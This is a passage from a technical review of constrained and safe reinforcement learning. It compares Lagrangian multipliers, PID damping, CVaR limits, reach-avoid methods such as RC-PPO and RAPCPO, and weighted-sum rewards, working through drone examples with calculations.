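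This argument holds only if there is a real requirement. Ramirez and colleagues say that penalties may suit soft preferences, or one objective among several, better than constraints do. By that standard, the drone's arrival and its avoidance of buildings are requirements. The designer wants battery use to be as low as possible, so it isn't a requirement unless the battery might run out. Their case therefore supports constraints on arrival and safety better than it supports the threshold X on cost. Whether a designer could choose X in advance is a separate question.

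They also answer some practical objections. Fixed penalties fit into ordinary training software, but so do Lagrangian methods, which added about 5% overhead per run in the classification test and under 2% in the sparsity test. Moderate tuning often gives an acceptable trade-off, but that trade-off may still violate a strict requirement. A model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, but a penalty doesn't prevent that either. The objection they take most seriously is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge.

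### How the multiplier moves

The basic Lagrangian method alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and adjusting the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-X)\big).$$

The multiplier λ rises when cost exceeds the threshold and falls when cost is below it, at a rate set by the step size η. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

Consider the drone on the launch pad again, with a cost limit of X = 7, and let q be the probability that it flies straight instead of drifting. Its expected cost is 4 + 6q, so the best policy within the limit is again to choose by a fair coin toss, with q = 0.5. Compared with drifting, flying straight adds 3 to the reward and 6 to the cost, so raising q improves the weighted sum when 3 − 6λ is positive. Suppose each policy update adds 0.1 · (3 − 6λ) to q, keeping q between 0 and 1, and let η = 0.1.

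Training starts with q = 1 and λ = 0. The cost is 10, which is 3 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.3. Flying straight is still worthwhile at that value of λ, so q stays at 1. The next update raises λ to 0.6, which makes 3 − 6λ equal to −0.6, so q falls to 0.94 and the cost to 9.6. The third update raises λ to 0.86 and lowers the cost to 8.3.

| Update | λ, basic method | Cost, basic method | λ, with damping | Cost, with damping |
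|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 9.6 | 0.77 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 8.3 | 0.63 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 6.5 | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 0.49 | 6.9 |

The basic method gets below the limit at the fourth update, but by then λ has reached 1.0, twice the value of 0.5 at which reward and cost balance. The cost therefore keeps falling, to 4.0, while λ slowly comes down. Then λ goes too low, and by the eleventh update the cost is back at 9.9. (Even at exactly λ = 0.5, every q gives the same weighted sum.)

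*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call *integral control*. It keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just when the penalty should be easing. Jumping straight to the best multiplier at each step would be no better. Because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, any violation would send λ to its maximum and any cost below the limit would send it to zero, which *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a bang-bang response.

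### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to add a term proportional to the current violation. This makes a PI (proportional-integral) controller:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ I_{k+1}+K_P\,(C(\pi_k)-X)\big),\qquad I_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ I_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-X)\big).$$

The table's last two columns use $K_P=0.2$. The multiplier jumps to 0.9 at once, because the violation is large, and falls as the violation shrinks. The cost dips only slightly below 7 before settling there.

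Their analysis also gives a condition for stability. With one variable x, a loss f to minimise and a constraint g(x) = 0, small continuous updates obey

$$\ddot x+\big(f''+\lambda g''+\beta\,(g')^2\big)\,\dot x+\alpha\,g\,g'=0,$$

where α is the integral strength and β the proportional strength. The equation describes a mass on a spring, with the bracket acting as friction. In the drone example, reward and cost are linear in q, so the second derivatives are zero and without β there is no friction at all. In the cosine example, f'' + λg'' is about −1.15 at the solution, which pushes x away from it. The proportional term adds 0.75β, so β must exceed about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues used a value of 12 and recovered the constrained solution at every level they tried. Without the proportional term, x either oscillated or got stuck at one end of the interval.

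A PID controller adds a derivative term, which raises λ when cost is climbing, even if still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers in Safety Gym. With the basic method, cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, proportional control damped the oscillation at four different cost limits. Updating the basic multiplier faster also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the robot collected less reward.

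Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and a basic one, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the strength of the derivative term on a task where a simulated car pushes a box. The policy violated the limit about 51% of the time with a strength of 1, and 99.8% of the time with 0.001. This weakens the argument from tuning, because damping adds coefficients that the designer has to tune. Those coefficients don't change which problem the agent is solving, but a badly tuned controller can still produce an unsafe policy.

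A threshold of zero makes training even harder. Because the cost can never fall below the threshold, a basic Lagrange multiplier can only rise or stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual Safety Gym threshold from 25 to 0 and found that the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward. It attributes this to unstable training, and the multiplier's inability to fall may be part of the reason.

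### A limit on the average

The main objection to the CMDP is that it limits only the expected cost. The drone with q = 0.5 meets a limit of 7 exactly, but half of its flights cost 10 and the rest cost 4. If the battery's capacity is 7, the drone runs out of power on half of its flights. For this reason, *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) considers the CMDP insufficient for applications such as autonomous driving.

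*Saute RL* measured how safety cost varied between runs on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. With a PID multiplier, the average cost was 13.7, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 48, and one in a hundred at least 83. With no constraint, the average was 19.9, and one run in a hundred had a cost of at least 68. These figures include runs from early in training, so inexperience explains some of the high costs. Even so, the constraint lowered the average cost without lowering the cost of the worst runs.

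The objection doesn't apply to the ban on unsafe states, which a threshold of zero preserves exactly. For positive thresholds, researchers have replaced the limit on average cost with stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability of an unsafe run, used in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021). In its experiments, two fixed weights both missed the required probability of safety. A basic Lagrange multiplier roughly met it but oscillated when the requirement was 90%, while a damped one did not oscillate.

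Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Yang and colleagues give a ten-step example in which an agent with no constraint earns 25 at a cost of 25, and the limit is 15. If the limit applies to the average over all runs, the best policy earns 15. If it applies to the average over the worst tenth of runs, the best policy that ignores the cost so far earns only 9.4, because it has to be cautious all the time. A policy that takes account of the cost so far earns 13.9, because it can take more risks while that cost is low and be careful once it is high. In this example, tracking the cost so far recovers most of the reward lost by protecting the worst runs.

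*Saute RL* uses the same idea to enforce the limit in every run, by adding the remaining safety budget to the state. On the driving task, its average cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of runs had no cost. Its task score was slightly lower, at 2.81 compared with 2.91 for the PID multiplier.

A limit on each run still allows dangerous individual actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a filter that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The filter divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and lowers the result in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action costs more than that, the filter substitutes a safer one. In four driving simulators, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The filter's guarantee holds only if it estimates costs accurately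 and a safe enough alternative always exists, and a car that is already skidding may not have one. The baseline was an agent trained without any constraint, so the results don't show how much the filter would add to a policy trained on a CMDP.

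## The case for solving the original problem directly

The constrained methods described so far limit cost or danger, but they still rely on the reward to get the agent to its goal. According to So and colleagues, this is the problem with both surrogates, the weighted-sum reward and the cost threshold. If reaching the goal only adds to the reward, the agent can reach it less often to save cost. The best policy for either surrogate may then differ from the best policy for the original problem, however well the training works.

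Pan and colleagues add that a score combining success with cost is hard to interpret. With a goal bonus of 31 and a cost weight of 1, a score of 11 could mean that the agent always reaches the goal at a cost of 20, or that it reaches the goal in half of all runs at an average cost of 4.5 per run. An algorithm that learns only this score can't determine whether the policy meets a requirement on how often the agent reaches the goal.

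Engineers can already solve the original problem in some cases. If they know the law of motion and need a path from only one start, they can use *trajectory optimisation*, which adjusts the whole path numerically until its cost stops falling. But they have to repeat the calculation for each new start, it is too slow to run during a flight, and it can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. Both groups of researchers want the agent to learn a policy that covers every start.

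### A cost allowance in the state

So and colleagues' algorithm is called reach constrained proximal policy optimisation (RC-PPO). It builds on *reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can reach a goal safely. To bring in cost, So and colleagues add two entries to the state x:

- The flag y is −1 while the run has been safe, and +1 from the first unsafe state onwards.
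- The allowance z starts at some value $z_0$ and falls by the cost of each step.

*Saute RL*, like RC-PPO, puts a remaining budget in the state. In Saute RL the designer fixes the budget's starting value, whereas RC-PPO solves for it.

Let g(x) be positive outside the goal and zero or negative inside it, for instance the distance to the goal's edge. With a constant C > 0, define

$$\hat g(x,y,z)=\max\{g(x),\ Cy,\ -z\}.$$

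This is zero or less only if the drone is in the goal, has never been unsafe and has not overspent its allowance. The *reach value* of a run is the lowest value that $\hat g$ takes at any time:

$$\tilde V=\min_t\ \hat g(x_t,y_t,z_t).$$

If the minimum over time is zero or less, at some moment the drone met all three conditions at once. The designer doesn't have to fix the finishing time in advance, because taking the minimum identifies it. With a sum over time, many steps far from the goal could outweigh the one step where the drone meets all three conditions.

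For example, suppose a flight has two steps that cost 4 and 6. The values of g along the way are 3, 1 and −5, and C is 5.

| Step | g | z, starting at 12 | ĝ | z, starting at 9 | ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

An allowance of 12 gives a reach value of −2, so the flight succeeds within it. An allowance of 9 gives 1, because the drone has exceeded the allowance by the time it arrives. With an allowance of 10, the last entry is 0, so 10 is the smallest allowance that works, and it equals the cost of the flight. If the drone clips a building at step 1, the flag changes to +1 and $\hat g$ is at least 5 from then on, so the reach value is 3 even with a very large allowance.

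The original problem therefore becomes

$$\min_{z_0}\ z_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi \tilde V^\pi(x_0,y_0,z_0)\le 0,$$

and So and colleagues prove that the two have the same solution. Optimisation textbooks call this the *epigraph form*: instead of minimising a quantity, one minimises an upper bound on it.

### One policy for every allowance

Training has two phases. At the start of each run in the first phase, the program draws $z_0$ at random from a range that the designer sets. A single network thus learns how to act under every allowance in that range. It improves by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, with the reach value in place of the usual sum of rewards. Ignoring discounting for the moment, the network learns this value from the recursion

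$$\tilde V(\hat x_t)=\min\{\hat g(\hat x_t),\ \tilde V(\hat x_{t+1})\},\qquad \hat x=(x,y,z).$$

The policy is randomised in this phase, because the update rule requires it.

In the second phase, the program makes the policy deterministic by keeping only the most likely action in each state, and refits the value function to the result. It then looks for the smallest allowance whose value is zero or less. A larger allowance never makes the goal harder to reach, so bisection works. In the two-start example, reaching the goal from B costs 30. A search over whole numbers from 0 to 64 would succeed at 32, fail at 16, 24 and 28, succeed at 30 and fail at 29, so it would return 30. Each trial only queries the learned value function, so it needs no extra runs. The agent can repeat the search in every state it enters, or a second network can learn the answers beforehand.

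The search would return cost thresholds of 10 for A and 30 for B, and the only policy that reaches a goal within both goes left from both starts. So and colleagues point out that a CMDP with these two thresholds would also recover the intended policy, and they describe RC-PPO as finding the best cost threshold for every start. A single threshold on the average cost is weaker, because an agent can take the high-cost goal from A and make up for it by failing more often from B. The designer of an RC-PPO agent only has to supply a range that contains the lowest costs, and the upper end can be set generously high, as with the large goal bonus.

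### Discounting, chance and unsafe failures

The recursion above isn't a *contraction*, a property that makes repeated updates converge to a single answer. So and colleagues restore it with a discount factor. If $m_t$ stands for the right-hand side of that recursion, the new value is

$$\gamma\,m_t+(1-\gamma)\,\hat g(\hat x_t).$$

This mixes the positive values of $\hat g$ before arrival into the result. At γ = 0.99, the two-step flight needs an allowance of about 10.04 instead of 10 for its value to reach zero. The error grows with the length of the journey. So and colleagues prove that the value of a successful run stays negative if

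$$\frac{\gamma^{T_{\max}}}{1-\gamma^{T_{\max}}}>\frac{G_{\max}}{\epsilon},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the length of the longest run, $G_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\hat g$, and $\hat g$ is below −ε whenever it is negative. For runs of 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the left side is only 0.58, so ε has to be large. They therefore set g to −300 everywhere inside the goal.

That may not be enough. By definition, $\hat g$ can't fall below minus the leftover allowance, which is almost zero when the allowance is tight. The theorem's condition therefore seems to fail at the tight allowances where the search relies on it, so the search will tend to return an allowance somewhat above the lowest cost.

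A more serious limit is that the proof of equivalence assumes deterministic dynamics. Suppose a gust of wind determines, with equal odds, whether a flight ends with a reach value of −10 or 5. The average is −2.5, which looks like success, but half the flights fail. As So and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption also rules out *domain randomisation*, in which designers vary the simulator's physics between runs so that the policy can cope with a real machine.

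They also note that two failing policies can have the same value even if only one is unsafe. The drone that clips the building has a reach value of 3, and so does a drone that hovers harmlessly at the start. When no safe route to the goal exists, the value does not favour the harmless failure. Finally, their convergence proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm with finitely many states, and it establishes convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

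### Success with a required probability

Pan and colleagues' algorithm, reach-avoid probability-constrained policy optimisation (RAPCPO), handles random outcomes. The designer chooses the required success probability p, and the algorithm needs to estimate, for each state, how likely the current policy is to succeed. It learns the solution of

$$V(x)=\max\big\{h(x),\ \min\{g(x),\ \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(x')]\}\big\},$$

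where x′ is the next state. Here g is −M in the goal and positive elsewhere, while h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V(x) is negative,

$$\Pr(\text{success from }x)\ \ge\ -\frac{V(x)}{M}.$$

They call a lower bound of this kind a *reach-avoid probability certificate*.

For example, suppose that a single move reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.99, V is 0.99 · (−0.9M + 0.1M) = −0.792M, which certifies a success probability of 0.79. Most of the shortfall from 0.9 comes from counting a crash as +M instead of zero. A simpler function, equal to 1 in the goal, 0 in unsafe states and γ times its expected next value elsewhere, would give 0.89. But that function provides no information until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. In the version above, g can shrink as the agent gets closer, so the agent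 can start learning before it reaches the goal.

Discounting weakens the bound on long journeys. The first section described a drone that always arrives at step 51 and another that arrives at step 29 in four runs out of five. If the second drone's failures are harmless, both have a certificate of about 0.60. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by

$$\phi(x)=\mathbb E[\gamma^T\mid\text{success}],$$

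the average discount at arrival over successful runs only. It is 0.60 for the first drone and 0.75 for the second, so the corrected estimates are 1.0 and 0.8, the true success probabilities.

Pan and colleagues say that the corrected figure is not a certified bound, but it seems to be one when all the quantities are exact. Wherever V is negative and the run continues, −V/M obeys the same recursion as the discounted success probability, which equals φ times the true probability. Everywhere else, −V/M is no larger than the discounted probability. It is therefore no larger in any state, and dividing it by φ gives a lower bound on the true probability. However, the algorithm has to estimate φ with a network trained on successful runs, and if that estimate is too low, the policy looks more reliable than it is. The uncorrected certificate has a similar weakness, because its proof applies to the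 exact solution of the equation and not to a network's approximation.

The algorithm also has to know where p is attainable, because it should minimise cost only in those states. These states aren't known in advance, so RAPCPO uses the current policy's corrected estimate and treats a state as attainable if the estimate is at least p. It treats other states as unattainable for now, even if a better policy could succeed from them, and trains only for reliability there until the estimate reaches p.

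In the attainable states, an update that lowers cost may also make success less likely. When the update for cost conflicts with the update for success, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other and adds the remainders. Pan and colleagues observe that this typically pushes the success probability above the required p, so the policy may have a higher cost than it needs to meet the requirement.

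Only the bound −V/M is guaranteed, and only for an exact solution. The estimated correction, the division of the states and the treatment of conflicting updates are heuristics. Assuming strict feasibility, Pan and colleagues also prove convergence, but only to a locally optimal policy for their surrogate.

### Probability first, cost second

A designer who doesn't want to choose p can ask for the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest success probability. This ordering is *lexicographic*, meaning that cost matters only when policies tie on success probability. In the two-start example, applying this ordering requires no rewards. Two deterministic policies reach a goal from both starts, at expected costs of 20 and 25, so the policy with cost 20 is best.

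Planning researchers have used this ordering for problems with unavoidable dead ends. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, breaks ties by the average cost of the runs that reach the goal, much as Kolobov and colleagues do for their Everest climbers. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, instead count the cost of every run, including the cost a failed run builds up before it fails. A large enough goal bonus produces this second ranking in a finite problem. Trevizan and colleagues report solving such problems up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

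In the second step, the planner has to compare only policies that actually attain the best chance of success. If it instead picked the lowest-cost action among those that preserve that chance, it would leave the drone on the launch pad forever, because staying there has no cost and always keeps guaranteed arrival possible.

Under a strict ordering, the planner also accepts any increase in cost for any gain in reliability. For example, it prefers a success probability of 0.9991 at cost 1,000 to one of 0.999 at cost 10. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, object that such planners often discard very efficient policies for negligible gains in safety. Setting a required success probability p avoids this, because reliability beyond p no longer takes priority over cost.

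Some reinforcement-learning methods prioritise safety less strictly. RESPO, a constrained method that So and colleagues compare with their own, estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state. As that probability rises, the training objective shifts from the usual mixture of reward and cost towards safety alone. In low-risk states, a multiplier still weighs cost against reward, so the method gives priority to safety but not to reaching the goal.

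### Arrival as the constraint

Pan and colleagues repeat So and colleagues' claim that the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem cannot be posed as a CMDP, which the first section called too strong when there is no discounting. For a finite problem, one can write the undiscounted CMDP down directly. End each run when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe state or hits a dead end. Let n(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends, and let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in s. Then solve

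$$\min_{n\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a n(s,a)=\rho(s)+\sum_{s',a'}n(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a'),\qquad \sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\,P(\mathcal G\mid s,a)\ge p.$$

The equation applies to every state where the run continues, and makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The last condition adds up the chances of stepping into the goal. Since a run ends there, this can happen at most once per run, so the sum is the success probability. The objective and both conditions are linear in n, and Roche and colleagues likewise treat a minimum success probability as a linear constraint. (If the agent can wait for ever, the designer must add an action for giving up, so that every run ends.)

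In the two-start example, where the agent goes left with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the problem is

$$\min\ 10-5p_A+15p_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.5+0.5\,p_B\ge p.$$

With p = 1, $p_B$ has to be 1. Going left from A then gives the lowest cost, so the solution is the intended policy, which has a cost of 20. The designer needs no goal rewards or cost threshold, and doesn't have to know that the two journeys cost 10 and 30.

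With p = 0.9, the agent abandons a fifth of the runs from B, and the expected cost falls to 17. All the failures are in runs from B because those cost the most to complete. Pan and colleagues prevent this by requiring a success probability of p from every state where it is attainable. Under that rule, the agent would abandon only a tenth of the runs from B, and the expected cost would be 18.5. The two requirements are equivalent when p = 1.

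In the example, each unit of success probability that the designer gives up reduces cost by 30 units, so a Lagrange multiplier on the success constraint must exceed 30 to keep the agent going left from B. The multiplier has the same effect as a bonus of that size at every goal. Solving the constrained problem is therefore another way to set a large goal bonus, with its size found during training.

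For p below 1, the objective itself can favour failure. In an example from Roche and colleagues, a safe action always leads to the goal at a total cost of 20. A risky action leads to the goal 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise to a dead end at a cost of 5. Its expected cost is 13, which is lower than the safe action's only because failed runs cost so little. If the designer requires success in 70% of runs, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time, for an expected cost of 16.5. This policy fails more often than the safe action, and its successful runs cost more on average, at 21.4.

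Roche and colleagues therefore minimise the average cost of successful runs alone, subject to a minimum success probability. This average is a ratio of two expectations, so the problem is not a standard CMDP. The best policy may also depend on the cost so far. In their example, an agent can make slow or quick attempts to reach a goal. A slow attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and failure leaves the agent where it was. A quick attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but failure leads to a dead end. For some required probabilities, the best plan is to make a fixed number of slow attempts and then a quick one. A policy based only on the current state can't do this because it can't count the attempts. Roche and colleagues prove that if costs are whole numbers and the budget is finite, it is enough to choose randomly between at most two deterministic policies that track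 the cost so far.

Their criterion no longer rewards low-cost failures, but it can still favour abandoning runs that begin in high-cost starts. In the two-start example with p = 0.5, an agent that fails every run from B has an average cost per successful run of 10, compared with 20 for the intended policy.

The claim about CMDPs holds for the discounted baselines that both groups of researchers use, because discounted arrival doesn't distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. Limiting the number of steps would keep undiscounted totals finite, with the remaining time added to the state. But most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, including RC-PPO and RAPCPO, rely on discounting.

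A second difficulty is that strict feasibility fails at p = 1, because no policy can succeed with probability above 1. A finite problem still has no duality gap, but the theorem of Paternain and colleagues for continuous states no longer applies. The multiplier also can never fall during training, as under a cost threshold of zero. Some runs will probably fail while training keeps the policy randomised, so the multiplier may keep growing long after it passes the value needed. If some policy can succeed with certainty, setting p = 0.99 restores strict feasibility. In the two-start example, the agent then abandons one run in fifty from B, and the expected cost falls from 20 to 19.7.

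## Whether any weight recovers the intended policy

In the two-start example, some weighted sum does produce the intended policy, because a Lagrange multiplier on arrival acts like a goal bonus. The finding by So and colleagues that no weight produces it is also correct, because they assume a different reward. A weighted sum can miss the intended policy for several unrelated reasons, and each has its own remedy.

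### A reward that ranks the goals wrongly

The rewards set by So and colleagues are 10 for the low-cost goal from A, 20 for the high-cost goal from A, and 20 for the goal from B. From A, going left is worth 10 − 10w and going right is worth 20 − 20w, so left is better only if w is above 1. From B, going left is worth 20 − 30w and the dead end is worth 0, so left is better only if w is below 2/3. Therefore, no weight w makes left the better choice from both A and B.

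| Weight | Best move from A | Best move from B | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | right | left | 20 | 25 |
| between 2/3 and 1 | right | right | 10 | 10 |
| above 1 | left | right | 5 | 5 |

The intended policy, which goes left from both starts, has reward 15 and cost 20. For weights w between 2/3 and 1, it has the lowest weighted sum of the four deterministic policies. At w = 0.8, for example, its weighted sum is −1, while the other three have sums of 0, 1 and 2.

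An agent could instead always go right from A and go left from B two times out of three. Its expected cost is 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · (2/3) · 30 = 20, the same as the intended policy's. Its expected reward is 0.5 · 20 + 0.5 · (2/3) · 20 = 16.67. (So et al. give 23.33, apparently because they left out the factor of one half for runs from B.) This policy fails in one run out of six and takes the high-cost goal in every run from A, yet on the surrogate's two totals it matches the intended policy on cost and beats it on reward.

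The problem is therefore in the rewards. A supporting line exists only at efficient points, and these rewards make the intended policy inefficient. Any other method of finding the best trade-off between these two totals would also rule it out if randomised policies are allowed.

By the large-bonus argument, giving the same bonus K at every goal recovers the intended policy in the example if w is positive and below K/30. With K = 20, any positive weight below 2/3 works, so the designer only has to raise the reward at the low-cost goal from 10 to 20.

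So and colleagues accept that other rewards would work, but say that nobody can construct them without already knowing the optimal policy. This is true of the repair they have in mind, which gives high rewards only along the optimal route, but not of every reward that would work, because a uniform bonus requires only an upper bound on the unavoidable cost.

The original rewards could also reflect what the designer values. Suppose the goal with the high cost from A is a customer who pays twice as much. Going there may then be the right decision, in which case a designer who asked for the lowest-cost arrival has stated the wrong problem. The example shows a failure of the weighted sum only if the designer values the goals equally but the rewards for reaching them differ.

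Such a mismatch can arise by accident when designers add rewards for progress towards a goal, which make learning easier. So and colleagues use a form of this *reward shaping* that adds γφ(x′) − φ(x) to each step, where φ is a function of the state, x is the current state and x′ the next one. Over a run that ends at step T, the discounted additions cancel except for

$$\gamma^T\varphi(x_T)-\varphi(x_0).$$

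The second term is the same for every policy. If φ is zero at every goal, the first term is zero, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. If φ differs between two goals, the shaping gives them different bonuses.

### A bonus that shrinks on the way

Even a uniform bonus can fail if the agent discounts it. In an invented example with γ = 0.9 and w = 1, arriving at step T earns $\gamma^T K$. From one start, the agent can take a fast route or a slow one. From a second start, only one move leads to a goal. The agent can also stay where it is at no cost.

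| Route | Plain cost | Discounted cost | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start, fast: 2 steps at cost 10 | 20 | 19.0 | 0.81K |
| First start, slow: 10 steps at cost 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.35K |
| Second start: 1 step at cost 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 0.90K |

The original problem doesn't discount costs, so the designer wants the slow route from the first start. The agent prefers it to staying put only if K is above 18.7, and prefers it to the fast route only if K is below 27.1. From the second start, the agent moves only if K is above 33.3. Hence no bonus produces the intended policy from both starts. Changing the weight doesn't help, because the best policy depends only on the ratio K/w. (So and colleagues discount the bonus by one step less. The three limits become 16.8, 24.4 and 30, and the conflict remains.)

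Without discounting, K has no upper limit. With discounting, a later bonus is worth less, so a larger bonus gives the agent a stronger reason to hurry. If K is a million, arriving eight steps earlier is worth about 460,000, and the agent takes the fast route at almost any cost. In general, the agent chooses the slow route over the fast one only if

$$K<w\,\frac{C_{\text{fast}}-C_{\text{slow}}}{\gamma^{T_{\text{fast}}}-\gamma^{T_{\text{slow}}}},$$

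where the costs are the discounted ones. As γ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the limit disappears.

At γ = 0.99, any K between 30.3 and 136 works for the three routes in the table, but longer routes bring the conflict back. If the fast route takes 20 steps at cost 1 and the slow one takes 100 steps at cost 0.1, the agent takes the slow route only if K is between 17.3 and 26.3, while the second start still requires a K above 30.3. The conflict depends on how long the routes are compared with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. Similarly, the drone on the launch pad drifts with the wind only if K/w is between about 6.7 and 40, so if another start had a high enough unavoidable cost, no ratio would work for both.

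Giving the agent a reward of (1 − γ)K for each step spent travelling removes its preference for arriving early, but also its preference for arriving at all. By step T, these rewards add up to a discounted total of $(1-\gamma^T)K$, which together with the discounted bonus makes exactly K for every arrival time. An agent that never arrives collects the per-step reward forever, which is also worth K.

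Another option is to add elapsed time to the state and multiply every reward and cost at step t by $1/\gamma^t$. This recovers the undiscounted problem but loses the benefits of discounting. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 152 at step 500.

Most of So and colleagues' tasks give the same bonus at every goal and use γ = 0.99, so discounting is a more likely source of error there than badly ranked goals.

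### A deterministic policy that a coin toss can beat

Suppose a drone has three deterministic policies. The first earns 0 at cost 0, the second earns 4 at cost 6, and the third earns 10 at cost 10. If the battery allows a cost of 6 per flight, the second is the best choice. In a weighted sum, where w is the weight on cost, the second beats the first only if w is below 2/3 and beats the third only if w is above 1.5. So no weight selects it, although neither of the other two dominates it. Researchers call such a point *unsupported*, because no supporting line passes through it.

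If the drone chooses between policies at random, following the third in 60% of flights and the first in the rest, it earns 6 on average at an average cost of 6. The second policy earns only 4 at the same cost, so a designer who cares only about averages loses nothing when the weighted sum skips it. As in the cosine example, the mixture doesn't help a designer who needs every run to respect the limit.

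The intended policy in the two-start example is also unsupported under So and colleagues' rewards. Only a policy that randomises at B dominates it. If the agent could use only deterministic policies, a cost threshold of 20 would recover the intended policy even with those rewards, but no weight would.

*AETDICE* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy depends on whether the designer scores average returns or averages the scores of individual runs. An agent has two objectives and three actions. One action returns 9 on the first objective and 1 on the second, another returns 1 and 9, and the third is more balanced. The designer scores a pair of returns by adding their logarithms, which favours balance. If the designer scores average returns, a fair coin toss between the two extreme actions is best, because it averages 5 on each objective and scores log 25. If the designer scores each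 run, the coin toss scores only log 9, the same as either extreme action, and the balanced action is best. Under a weighted sum, the best action is the one that returns 9 on the objective with the larger weight. At equal weights the two extreme actions tie, and both still score higher than the balanced action.

Turning the weight into a multiplier doesn't remove the problem. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many methods that look different still rely on weighted sums. Its example is C-MORL, which first trains policies at fixed weights and then maximises one objective subject to limits on the others. In practice, multipliers enforce those limits, so at any moment the agent is maximising a weighted sum. For the drone's three policies, a multiplier below 1 selects the third and a multiplier above 1 selects the first. As the multiplier moves back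 and forth across 1, the cost jumps between 10 and 0 and is never 6.

The *Tchebycheff* method combines the objectives differently and can reach the middle policy. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best attainable value. Here the best reward is 10 and the best cost is 0. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls of the three policies are 10, 6 and 10, so the method selects the middle one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a smoothed version, restricted to safe policies, and reports that it covers every efficient trade-off among them.

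An ordinary algorithm can't optimise the largest shortfall directly, because it depends on totals over the whole run and doesn't split into a reward for each step. The method also can't recover a policy that the rewards make inefficient. If the drone may randomise, a fair coin toss between the first and third policies has a largest shortfall of 5 and again beats the middle one.

### A weight at which everything ties

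For a fixed weight, an agent never needs to randomise. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) explains why for one-off choices. The weighted sum of a mixture is the average of the weighted sums of its parts, so the mixture can't score higher than its best part. The same holds for whole runs, whereas constrained problems often have only randomised solutions.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that when a constrained solution has to randomise, some deterministic policy has the same weighted sum at the right multiplier. The weighted sum therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the randomised policy that the designer wants.

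The two-start example shows this if the designer accepts failure in a tenth of all runs. The lowest-cost policy then goes left from B four times out of five. With a uniform bonus and w = 1, the agent always goes left from B if K is above 30 and never does if K is below 30. At exactly 30, every probability of going left is equally good, so the reward does not favor four out of five over any other.

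In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' *monitoring problem*, the tie includes every policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. The designer wants it to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two available moves by a fair coin toss in every state, so that the agent spends a third of its time at each of the three locations.

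The weighted-sum reward is 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in the first region and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the second.

| Multipliers | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| both below 1 | leave each region at once, spending half the time at the base |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | stay in the first region for ever |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | stay in the second region for ever |
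| both exactly 1 | anything |

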